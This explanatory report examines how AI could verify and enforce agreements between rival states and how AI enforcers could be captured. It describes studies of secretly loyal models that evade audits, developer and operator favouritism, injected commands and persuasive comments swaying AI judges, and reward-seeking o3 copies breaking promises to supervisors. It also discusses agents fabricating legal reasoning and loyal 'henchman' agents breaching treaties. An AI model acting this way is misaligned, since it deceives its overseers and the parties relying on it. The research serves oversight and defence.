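Cryptographers can sometimes get an answer without anyone reading the secrets. In secure multi-party computation, the parties run a calculation together on their private data and learn only the result. Suppose three companies want to know how many thousand AI chips they own in total. Each company splits its number into three random pieces, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. A company with 30 thousand chips might split 30 into 75, −62 and 17. Each company then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, but no company has seen enough pieces to work out another's number.

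Other versions can do any calculation that someone can write as simple logical steps. Their secrecy depends on mathematics instead of a model's good behaviour, so they are better for counting chips. But nobody knows how to write the question "does this project break the treaty?" as such steps.

The parties could run a language model as the secret calculation, but this is very slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a method that takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of one) with a small model. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours.

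Neither cryptography nor an AI inspector guarantees that the inputs are true. A company that enters 30 when it owns 300 will make the total wrong without anyone noticing. An AI inspector could at least ask for the company's electricity bills to check the figure.

### How a distant party checks the inspector

Before handing over secrets, a party needs to know that the agreed program is really running. Remote attestation, which the Airlock also uses, works roughly like this:

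1. The chip's maker builds a unique secret key into the chip and certifies a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. The parties examine the inspector's software and calculate the hash of the version they have agreed on.
3. When the computer starts, the chip calculates the hash of the software it actually loads.
4. A party sends the chip a new random number, so that nobody can reply with an old statement.
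5. The chip signs the hash and the number together.
6. The party checks the signature, the hash and the number. If all three are right, it sends its encrypted data and the key to read them.

The chip also encrypts its memory, so the computer's owner can't simply read the data while the inspector is working. Duddu and He built a prototype on Intel and Nvidia hardware in which attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time.

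The signature shows only that certain software started on a genuine chip. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers the chip maker's role the hardest part to accept. Anyone who controls the maker's keys could sign a false statement without having the chip. A state that remembers Crypto AG might reasonably refuse to depend on keys from a company in a rival's territory.

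Physical tampering is another weakness. Chip makers designed these protections mainly against people who control a computer's software. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat them, some of which require physical access to the machine. A cloud company can use locked cages and cameras to keep intruders out, but under a treaty the inspected state may own the building. Gloria Z thinks open chip designs and years of testing could fix many flaws, but considers today's hardware too vulnerable for a treaty between hostile states.

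The hash can also miss a setting that changes how the software behaves, and it identifies the model without showing whether someone trained it to favour one side. It also doesn't prove that the computer erases the secrets afterward. Shumailov and colleagues noted in 2025 that two of Nvidia's main AI chips had no built-in way to guarantee erasure, so operators had to use measures such as switching the chips off between jobs.

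### Leaks and forged records

Even with perfect hardware, the inspector's answers can leak secrets. A single "yes" or "no" usually reveals little, but the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one item among a million. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them. Even one answer can sometimes reveal too much. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, just confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

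Free-text answers are riskier. Duddu and He used questions designed to make three small models reveal protected details from private data. Without safeguards, the models leaked something in 49–100% of their answers. Extra training, plus a second model that checked and rewrote suspicious answers, cut this to 4% or less. But even at 2% per question, someone who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one leak. The real rate may also be higher, because the same type of model filtered the answers and judged whether they leaked, so both could miss the same paraphrased leaks.

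A bare verdict protects secrets best but is the hardest to challenge. If the inspector reports only that a company broke the deal, the company can't tell which file the inspector may have misread, and the other side has no evidence to show anyone else. Forethought's fuller report would make disputes easier to settle but would reveal more.

The inspector may also be reading forgeries. A cheating company could build a convincing copy of its systems with the incriminating files removed, and attestation wouldn't detect this because it checks only the inspector. Forethought suggests building prototypes to tell real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how often they succeed. An inspector could look for contradictions between payrolls, e-mails and power use, but AI makes it easier to forge thousands of consistent documents. The inspector should therefore give more weight to evidence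 that the inspected party can't produce by itself, such as a chip maker's delivery records.

### What limits on AI development would require

An agreement to limit AI is a hard test for confidential inspection, because the evidence includes some of the world's most valuable trade secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

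Scher and colleagues don't rely on AI inspectors, so the last column of this table only suggests where one might help.

| What the coalition has to verify | Main evidence in the draft | What an AI inspector could add |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hiding a large group of chips | Supply records, power use, intelligence, surprise inspections | Finding contradictions in the records |
| Monitored chips aren't doing banned training | Physical access to the chips | Reading logs without exposing customers' data |
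| Permitted training uses only approved methods | Inspectors' checks | Reading the code and reporting only a verdict |
| Nobody is doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Reading project files |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would first need major investment in equipment.

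Showing that the records are complete is much harder than showing that they are accurate. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If its owner secretly diverts 1% of that capacity, the hidden work adds up to nearly 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days. The owner could break the treaty even if every signed statement about the declared work were true.

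The limits would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, three years from now a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

### The Glass Perimeter

Another MIRI proposal, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that rival states won't trust the same advanced chip. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own computers. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* calls the design the "Glass Perimeter", because data cross between the two sides' equipment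 through glass fibre.

1. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, copies the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. One copy goes to a simple device that the inspecting state trusts.
2. The device sends out only hashes. The data centre's owner calculates the same hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The owner keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce them exactly.
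4. The inspecting state picks hashes at random. The owner puts the matching data into a sealed environment inside the data centre, together with whatever is necessary to repeat the calculation, such as the AI model.
5. Separate computers, trusted by the owner, the inspecting state and a third party, repeat the calculation and check whether the treaty allowed it.
6. If they agree, a short verdict leaves through another splitter, so both states see exactly the same message.

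The inspecting state's computer reads real secrets in step 5 but can't send them back to that state. The owner relies on walls, guards and glass that its engineers can examine under a microscope, so it doesn't have to trust a foreign chip.

Random checks are also efficient, because the number needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. If a share *f* of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. So 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the traffic is illicit, and 10,000 lower that limit to 0.03%. As with the re-checks in Gujarat, random checking works far better against habitual cheating than against a single breach, such as one request for help with a weapon.

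Hidden training is harder to catch because it may send little data outside. Even checking declared training could mean rerunning a long stretch of work on the whole data centre. Cankaya suggests also testing the chips' memory. The inspecting state would fill the memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A computer secretly storing something else would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from another machine would take measurably longer. The same test could help show that an AI inspector's computer had erased what the inspector read.

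If one check in 100,000 fails because of a technical error, 10,000 checks a day will produce a false alarm about every ten days. A state that treats each false alarm as cheating will soon wreck the treaty, but if every state ignores failed checks, a cheater can pass off violations as errors. A device could also be rigged to leak one bit of information by failing. Cankaya therefore wants the states to agree on a maximum number of faults.

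The three computers also need to reach the same verdict, which should be feasible when they repeat a calculation but is harder when they judge whether someone used a model for a banned purpose. If they all use the same AI model to judge this, they will share its biases. Different models would sometimes disagree about close cases, and every disagreement would trigger an investigation.

### What human inspectors can still do better

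The Glass Perimeter can't monitor a data centre that nobody knows about. Human inspectors with access to a whole laboratory can follow a power cable to a locked room, or ask a researcher why a project disappeared from the records. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first, and also want interviews with researchers. But inspectors remember what they see, and a spy agency can recruit them.

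One way to protect secrets is to limit what inspectors see. *If you can't trust, then verify* reports that for about two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked what left an American plant in Utah. The inspectors could look for missiles without seeing how the factories worked. Checking what leaves a site is less effective for AI, because a model can fit on a portable drive.

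Human inspectors could instead check the building, the wiring and the number of chips, while sealed computers read the data. Banned research would probably remain the weakest point. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which makes interviews feasible. But a dozen of them could develop an idea on a whiteboard and leave no file for an AI to read, so the treaty would depend largely on one of them reporting it.

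## Could AI make promises between rival states binding?

Inspectors usually find a breach of an agreement after it has happened. As AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) take over more of the work of companies and governments, developers could also build agents that refuse to commit the breach.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe uses two AI developers, X and Y, to show why a deal might need such agents. The two firms would rather split the profits from advanced AI and follow the same safety rules than race each other. But X worries that Y will tell its AI agent to make Y's shares as valuable as possible. The agent could then create a second agent that secretly earns money and pays it directly to Y's shareholders. If the technology earned 100 billion and 90 billion of it bypassed Y, X's half share would shrink from 50 billion to 5 billion. Y's agent might also corrupt the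 courts where X would sue. So X won't sign, even if Y's managers intend to share.

O'Keefe's remedy is a contract that requires both firms to use only law-abiding agents and to instruct those agents to treat the contract as binding. A neutral inspector would check the agents confidentially, and any unclear term would be read as restricting what the agents may do. Neither firm could use an AI lawyer against the other without giving the other firm equal access to the same technology. O'Keefe doubts that this would be completely reliable, but thinks it would give each firm much more assurance.

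### From laws to treaties

A law-following AI carries out its user's orders but refuses illegal ones, and it won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that such AI may matter most in government. Officials who break the law often have immunity, or can hope for a pardon. Conscience and fear of prison still restrain many of them, but an AI agent that is merely loyal has neither. Few scholars at the workshop disputed that the threat of legal liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff.

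In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) extend the idea to agreements between states. They call a loyal but lawless agent a "henchman", and argue that henchmen cause trouble even for a government that means to keep its word. A henchman might break a treaty on its own initiative because the breach would help its state. Other governments couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and might assume someone had. Henchmen are also unlikely to leak to the press. In experiments the paper cites, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

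### How a treaty-following agent would decide

States would first agree on a treaty that their agents can consult. Each state would then design its agents to follow orders except where doing so would breach that text. Suppose the treaty bans attacks on the other side's power grid, and an officer tells an agent to map weaknesses in the grid's software. The agent could work through these steps:

1. It checks whether the order, or its own plan for carrying it out, raises a question under the treaty.
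2. It finds the relevant clause and considers the plausible readings. Is mapping a weakness part of an "attack"?
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of the treaty's court.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach and compares this with the risk that the treaty allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and perhaps suggests another approach. Otherwise it goes ahead.

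The limit in step 4 matters because agents make so many decisions. If the limit is 5%, and a state's agents take 1,000 actions that each have a 4% chance of being a breach, they will commit 40 breaches on average. If all 1,000 actions depend on the same reading of one clause, there is a 4% chance that all of them are breaches. A lower limit would prevent some of these breaches, but agents would then refuse more lawful orders, which can also be dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it.

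Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that these treaties could be far more detailed than ordinary ones, because agents can search very long documents quickly. A treaty might contain separate rules for a single military base or undersea cable, or rules that apply only if somebody invents a particular technology. Agents would then have less to interpret, but diplomats would have to negotiate more rules and could more easily write some that contradict each other.

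In 2025, Maas and Olasunkanmi considered AI agents still too brittle and unreliable for this job. A main concern was that an agent's written reasoning may not be what produced its decision. The agent could settle on the answer its government wants and then construct a legal argument for it, and a sufficiently skilled agent might do this without human lawyers noticing. They suggest that states could test the agents until both sides accept the answers, much as people accept a judge whose mind they can't read. That works only if the agents behave the same way outside the tests.

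### Whose reading of the treaty?

By default, agents would interpret treaties under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under its rules, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving words their ordinary meaning in light of their context and the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since they signed it.

Somebody could falsify that record. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network called Pravda that produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A state could flood the internet with false reports of how its rivals apply a treaty, hoping that their agents would adopt a reading that suits it. The parties could prevent much of this by restricting agents to an authenticated archive.

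A harder problem is that each state supplies its own interpreters. A government's lawyer looks for a defensible reading of a clause that suits the government, rather than the best reading, as a neutral judge would. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests when several readings are defensible. One state's agents might therefore decide that it may map a rival's power grid, but treat the same mapping by the rival as an attack. These agents would fail a swap test, because their ruling depends on which state acted, yet their government could still call them treaty-following.

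A special court could narrow these differences. The states could require all their agents to follow its rulings, and the court could decide hypothetical cases in advance so that both sides' agents start from the same answers. This would take much of the judging away from the parties, but it would also make the court a valuable target for capture, since one biased ruling could change the behaviour of every agent on both sides. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the WTO's Appellate Body as a warning about poor design. The Claims Tribunal in The Hague, where an outsider can fill an empty seat, would be a better model.

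### Who answers for the agent?

International law holds a state responsible for what its officials do, and for what others do under its instructions or control. These rules assume that the actors are human. If the rules didn't cover AI agents, an agent could do what a treaty forbids without any state being legally in breach. An agent might even exploit this gap by reasoning that the treaty binds only states and their officials, and that an AI is neither.

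Some scholars would make AI agents legal persons, but Maas and Olasunkanmi advise against giving them that status in international law because it would separate the agents from the states that made the promise. They argue that existing rules can cover an agent if its state supplies the computing power and instructions and can stop it at any time. The safest course is for the treaty to make each state responsible for every agent it deploys. That would settle who is to blame for a breach, but somebody would still have to impose a penalty.

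### What stops a state from running other agents?

A government could publicly deploy a million AI agents that follow a treaty while secretly keeping a thousand that would break it on command. It could also let a friendly company run the secret agents and deny knowing about them.

Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that large data centres are hard to hide. A state might rent computers abroad, disguise a site as a bitcoin mine or build underground, but its rivals can track chips, study electricity use and send spies. For the agents that a state declares, inspectors could confirm that nobody has altered the approved model, or the agents could connect to a certified server that audits a random sample of their legal judgements. The treaty could also hold each state responsible for all AI agents operating from its territory, so that it could no longer use the friendly company as an excuse.

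This is a reasonable answer for agreements that a state could only break with an enormous amount of AI, because running millions of secret AI agents would require a huge data centre. It is less convincing for a single cyberattack, which might take only a few agents and a room full of chips. The more of a state's work its declared agents do, the more their refusals would constrain it, but human soldiers and spies could still break a treaty themselves.

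Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a similar idea, in which the United States would reassure its rivals by training its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They identify problems that would remain even if nobody ran hidden agents:

- An agent that refuses to attack a rival might still help to invent something that people later use in an attack.
- An agent might help to build a successor that lacks the rule. Each generation could refuse to build such a successor, but then people might be unable to correct a badly chosen rule.
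- Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove the refusals that training gave it.

The last problem is especially serious when power is shifting. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents could make some promises nearly irrevocable, but a rising state would still own its agents. Once it no longer feared its rivals, it could expel the inspectors and retrain the agents to ignore the treaty. The design is therefore most useful to a state that intends to keep its word and needs to show that its agents won't break it, and much less useful for binding a state that changes its mind.

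Collateral might help make promises between rival states binding. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money in an escrow account, the chips could stay there indefinitely and still be useful to their owner. But a state with overwhelming military power might take them back by force, or decide it could manage without them.

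Patell and Guest also point out that rivals may not need complete reassurance. In the earlier two-year example, the declining side would prefer the promised split to immediate war if it thought the promise had at least a 75% chance of holding.

### An enforcer that rivals build together

If the rival states controlled an enforcer jointly, neither could retrain it alone. Finnveden and colleagues, who suggest giving such an AI the military means to enforce a compromise, expect agreement to be a bigger obstacle than cost, because a world with such AI could be extremely rich. Rather than settle everything at once, the rivals could start with an arrangement meant to last a few decades, then extend it as they learned more. All of this assumes that people can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, which no one yet knows how to do.

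*Freeing Thucydides* argues that rival states might well choose to have an AI guarantee their agreements. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. The essay starts from Fearon's point that there is some settlement both sides would prefer to war, and adds that even rivals with completely incompatible goals could draw lots, like Powell's claimants to a throne. If an AI could guarantee the result, each side would do better to give up its "hard power", mainly military force, in return for a secure share.

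The essay cites the American states and the members of the European Union as precedents, because both groups created an authority above themselves. These examples are less encouraging than they sound, because the American states fought a civil war about seventy years after their constitution took effect, and the EU's members kept their own armies.

### Could AIs construct the deal?

The argument in *Freeing Thucydides* depends on two conditions. AIs must be able to construct the deal, and people must trust the AIs.

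To construct the deal, the rivals must find acceptable terms and build something that will apply them. Terms could be impossible to find if the rivals valued each other's losses for their own sake, because the destruction in a war would then count as a benefit. The essay treats this case as contrived. Leaders who want to punish a rival are common, but few would ruin their own country to do it.

Building the enforcer looks harder. Examining a model's weights doesn't show how it will behave, one side might sabotage a system that both had trained, and every method of checking needs checking itself. *Freeing Thucydides* responds that the rivals only need enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative. It guesses that very capable AIs could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights, or keep the new system's weights in joint custody. AI systems will plausibly become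 much better than people at such checks, but they will also become better at sabotage.

The rivals would also have to decide how much force to hand over. Like Genoa's podestà, an AI enforcer could have just enough force to tip the balance, and side with whichever state was attacked. Both states would keep most of their weapons, and either could still defeat it. But as in Genoa, the balance would fail if one side became much stronger than the other. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that rivals would prefer to give up their hard power for good. That would solve the problem, but nobody could then dismiss the enforcer, and Weingast's dilemma would apply to the whole world.

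The handover is risky because the state that disarms first is in the same position as the bicycle buyer who pays first. Small steps would reduce the risk. If two states each had 100 missiles and took turns handing over 10, neither would ever be more than 10 behind. The essay predicts that agreements will grow in roughly this way, perhaps very quickly. The early steps would be a good test of whether the states comply but a poor test of the AI enforcer, because it could do far less harm with 10 missiles than with all 200.

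### Would people trust it?

The essay argues that human trust would not be a great obstacle, because by the time such a deal is possible, leaders will already rely on AI to run much of their armies and economies. Those AIs would negotiate the deal and explain to leaders why it was better than the alternatives.

This seems too optimistic. A president might trust the AI that runs the navy because the navy can inspect it, correct it and switch it off. Those reasons don't apply to a system that a rival helped to build and that the president can't switch off alone. If the president accepts the deal on an AI adviser's word, the deal's safety depends on the adviser's honesty as well as the enforcer's.

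### War before the deal is ready

A reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become intolerable and "the situation ends in fire", and asked whether AI would improve cooperation faster than it raised the risk of somebody taking everything. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but predicts that the same danger will push rivals to negotiate.

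Both effects are likely, so the outcome depends heavily on timing. Suppose the side falling behind has a 5% chance of attacking each year. The chance of war before the rivals have an enforcer they trust is then about 10% if building it takes two years, and about 40% if it takes ten. Nobody knows the real figures, and Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. They add that the danger depends on what rivals believe, so a state might attack to stop an advantage that its opponent was never going to achieve.

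The leading side may also refuse to negotiate. States have reason to settle because war would harm every side, but one state might outgrow the others without having to fight. In Fearon's model, a side that is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting won't accept less than everything in dispute. Rivals therefore have the best reason to make a deal while each still fears losing, but they may not have an AI that could enforce it by then.

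### A joint laboratory

The United States and China might begin by developing AI together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and making the merged lab the best in the world. They reject disarmament because both countries would lose AI's enormous civilian benefits. Sharing would sacrifice much less, because one country can copy a model without taking it away from the other. But a simple promise to share isn't credible, since either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.

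Both governments would direct their AI investment to the joint laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models about equally, because a country running one copy of the model for every 10,000 the other ran would still be far behind. As long as no other laboratory had a better model, neither country would need to fear that the other was ahead.

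Secrecy is again the weak point, because China or the United States could take the joint model home, improve it in a hidden laboratory and end up ahead. The joint laboratory would therefore guarantee both countries a good model, but not equally good ones. Its size would still make cheating harder, because a country working in secret would have to outdo the combined talent and computers of both countries while diverting its own from the joint project.

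Goldstein and Salib want to preserve a balance of power and don't propose an enforcer. But a joint laboratory would give engineers from both countries first-hand knowledge of how the base model was trained, which they would need before trusting a jointly built enforcer. They would also have to create a third version of the model that neither government could alter alone.

### Less trust or stronger enforcement

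Treaty-following agents require less trust, but a jointly built enforcer could bind states more tightly.

| | Treaty-following agents | Jointly built enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the AI | Each state controls its own agents | Both states together, or nobody once it has enough force |
| Whom it can restrain | The AI agents that follow the treaty | Governments, armies and AI agents |
| What a rival has to believe | The other state has no dangerous hidden agents and won't retrain the declared ones | The enforcer is neutral and will stay that way |
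| What happens if it fails | The treaty may collapse, but both states keep their weapons | The states may be unable to defend themselves |

States could try treaty-following agents on a narrow ban, with a joint court to interpret it and chips held abroad as collateral. If the agents failed, the states would lose the treaty but could still defend themselves. That makes this design much easier to accept and probably the better place to start.

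AI would be least able to make promises binding when the balance of power shifts between states, as Fearon and Powell describe. A jointly built enforcer with enough force could still hold a rising state to its promise, but both states would have to give a machine the power to defeat them before they could know how it would use that power.

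## By what routes could an AI enforcer be captured?

A language model acting as an enforcer has no salary, pension or relatives, so offering it money achieves nothing. For the same reason, the threat of dismissal, on which Becker and Stigler's remedy for bribery relies, can't deter it. Someone who wants a favourable ruling will therefore target the people and systems around the model.

| Who could bend the enforcer | What they control | Earlier parallel |
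|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training | The spy agencies that secretly owned Crypto AG |
| The operator | Instructions, updates and access | The Visconti clan, which took over the office of podestà in Pisa |
| A party to the agreement | Evidence and arguments | Iraq, which hid documents from UN inspectors |
| A supplier or government | Chips, money or legal permission | The United States, which blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body |
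| The AI system itself | Its own conduct | None that is close |

The case in the last row isn't strictly capture, because no outsider influences the enforcer, but the parties would be just as badly off.

### The developer

A developer could secretly train a model to favour someone. This report calls this a hidden loyalty. The conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. That actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the AI company.

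*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, distinguishes loyalties by how often they are active and how much freedom the model has in serving them. An AI judge with a very narrow loyalty might rule for one company whenever the case file contains a certain phrase. With a very broad loyalty, the judge would look for ways to help the company in every case, perhaps by interpreting a clause in an unrelated party's contract so that the ruling sets a precedent useful to the company.

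Researchers have already built models with narrow secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an older open model, to favour a particular person or group under specific conditions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, auditors with realistic access, who could only question the models, failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly about a loyalty never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Even a confession would not be conclusive, because models sometimes invent them. Lamerton and Roger therefore told their graders to disregard confessions that named the right beneficiary but the wrong trigger.

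This proves that hiding a loyalty is possible, but not that anyone has done it in a commercial model. Broad loyalties may also be hard to plant. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that training often teaches a model something other than what the trainer intended. In one experiment, researchers trained models on examples of insecure code, and the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. A developer that tried to create a broadly loyal judge might get one that exposes the plot by behaving strangely in unrelated cases. But a party that wants to win one very important case needs only a narrow loyalty.

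A model can also favour its maker without anyone planning it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own maker than to the others. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its own maker and entirely unfavourable to the other companies.

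Discussing the news is a much looser task than applying a contract, so the same models might still judge their makers fairly, but it would be foolish to rely on that. A model shouldn't decide a case in which its own developer is a party. The parties should also ask whether the model is as lenient toward the developer's investors and large customers, which the experiment didn't test.

An owner's views can influence a model even if the owner never asks for it. Users of xAI's Grok 4 could see its searches, and in July 2025 they noticed that it often looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI called this undesirable and promised a fix. The company attributed the behavior to the model's knowledge of who had made it. An AI judge that consulted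 its owner's opinions before ruling would be captured in the sense used here, whatever the owner intended.

Outsiders could also tamper with training, by breaking in or by recruiting an employee. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), an employee would risk criminal prosecution, while a state would risk diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. The attacker with the most money and skill therefore has the least to fear, which is the opposite of what Becker and Stigler's remedy requires. A state might also want much more than favourable rulings. If the enforcer had enough force to defeat both sides, whoever it was secretly loyal to could use it to seize power.

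### The operator

An operator can capture a model by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found that even an innocent-looking change may matter. In the study, eight models advised a fictional company on spending for research, marketing or equipment. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company was on course to miss this target by $30,000, so cutting research or marketing would secure the bonus.

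The instructions for every model included being objective and differed only in two sentences, which specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When a bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the research or marketing budget, compared with an extra 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.065), but a follow-up supports the finding. With the model still reporting to the chief executive, the extra cut was 12.2% if the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2% if it belonged to another executive. When the choice was about equipment, which didn't affect the bonus, the models showed no such response.

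Two companies could read "you report to the operator" in an AI judge's instructions and see nothing wrong. Remote attestation would then confirm only that the judge was running the instructions they had approved. The experiment is only suggestive, because business advice leaves more room for favouritism than a contract's terms do, three of the eight models showed no significant response to their own chief executive's bonus, and several of the models were old or small.

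A single employee may be able to make a much cruder change. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions, CNBC Africa reported. The company then introduced safeguards to prevent employees from making such changes without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

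Users spotted the problem within a day because the answers were obviously out of place. A new instruction telling an AI judge to be strict about late paperwork would be much harder to spot. The rule would formally apply to both sides equally, but it would favor companies with legal departments over customers without lawyers.

### The parties

Each party writes part of what an AI judge reads. The crudest way to exploit this is to hide a command in the evidence telling the model how to rule. This rarely works on models that can answer only with a probability, a score or a choice from a list. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) cites a test in which such commands steered only 1.8% of decisions by Jev, one of these models.

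Argument worked much better. Wang and colleagues wrote comments that proposed a different reading of what was already in the record, without adding facts or giving orders. For example, one sarcastic review called a film "best enjoyed by frat boys", and two comments that treated this phrase as praise moved Jev's rating from negative to neutral. Across three sets of questions, such comments overturned 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and 47–67% of the correct decisions made by five other models. Since the facts hadn't changed, the researchers counted every reversal as an error.

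Their defence is to run the decision again without the outsiders' comments and to reject any change that depends on them. It blocked every attack they tried. That suits a company that uses AI to sort customer complaints, but a judge can't ignore what the parties argue. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge who never yields to a good argument is a bad judge, and so is one who always sides with the most convincing advocate. To measure where models fall between these extremes, they had AI advocates of varying skill argue 15 real appeals on which human judges had disagreed.

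Style alone can also help a weak case. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques on models marking solutions to problems. Persuasive language often raised the marks of flawed solutions. Every model was vulnerable, and combining techniques made the effect stronger.

Persuading a real AI judge may be harder, though. Wang and colleagues let their attacker query the model up to 100 times per case and see how close each attempt came. Their attacker also had no opponent, whereas in a real dispute the other side could rebut its claims, for example by explaining why "best enjoyed by frat boys" isn't a compliment. Suttle and Lillis cite earlier research which found that larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade.

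### Whoever can switch it off

An AI enforcer needs chips, electricity, money and permission to operate, and anyone who can withdraw one of these can use that power to influence it. Even though the model itself can't be frightened, the company operating it can be pressured into changing it. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from AI arbitration and $2 billion a year from other work for one government. If that government threatens to take its business elsewhere unless the company alters the AI to suit it, refusing would cost the company forty times what the arbitration brings in.

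Shutting down an AI judge can favour one side even if no ruling changes. A party that owes $10 million and can earn 5% on it gains $500,000 for every year the judge is shut down. Iran had a similar advantage at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. A legislature could give debtors the same advantage by refusing to enforce the AI's awards.

Switching to another supplier may not help much. As Hammond and colleagues note, the cost of building the most advanced models limits how many organisations can do it, and a government may have power over several of them at once. The best evidence for this danger comes from human institutions such as the Appellate Body, but it largely applies to AI too, because the pressure falls on the people and equipment that the AI depends on.

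### An enforcer with aims of its own

Training could leave an AI system with aims that nobody chose, and the parties might not know what to guard against. Human judges also have their own aims, but the parties can usually guess them. The Genoese wrote rules against marriage and business deals because they knew what might tempt a podestà.

A model may learn to do whatever earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the two are indistinguishable.

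*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

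| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

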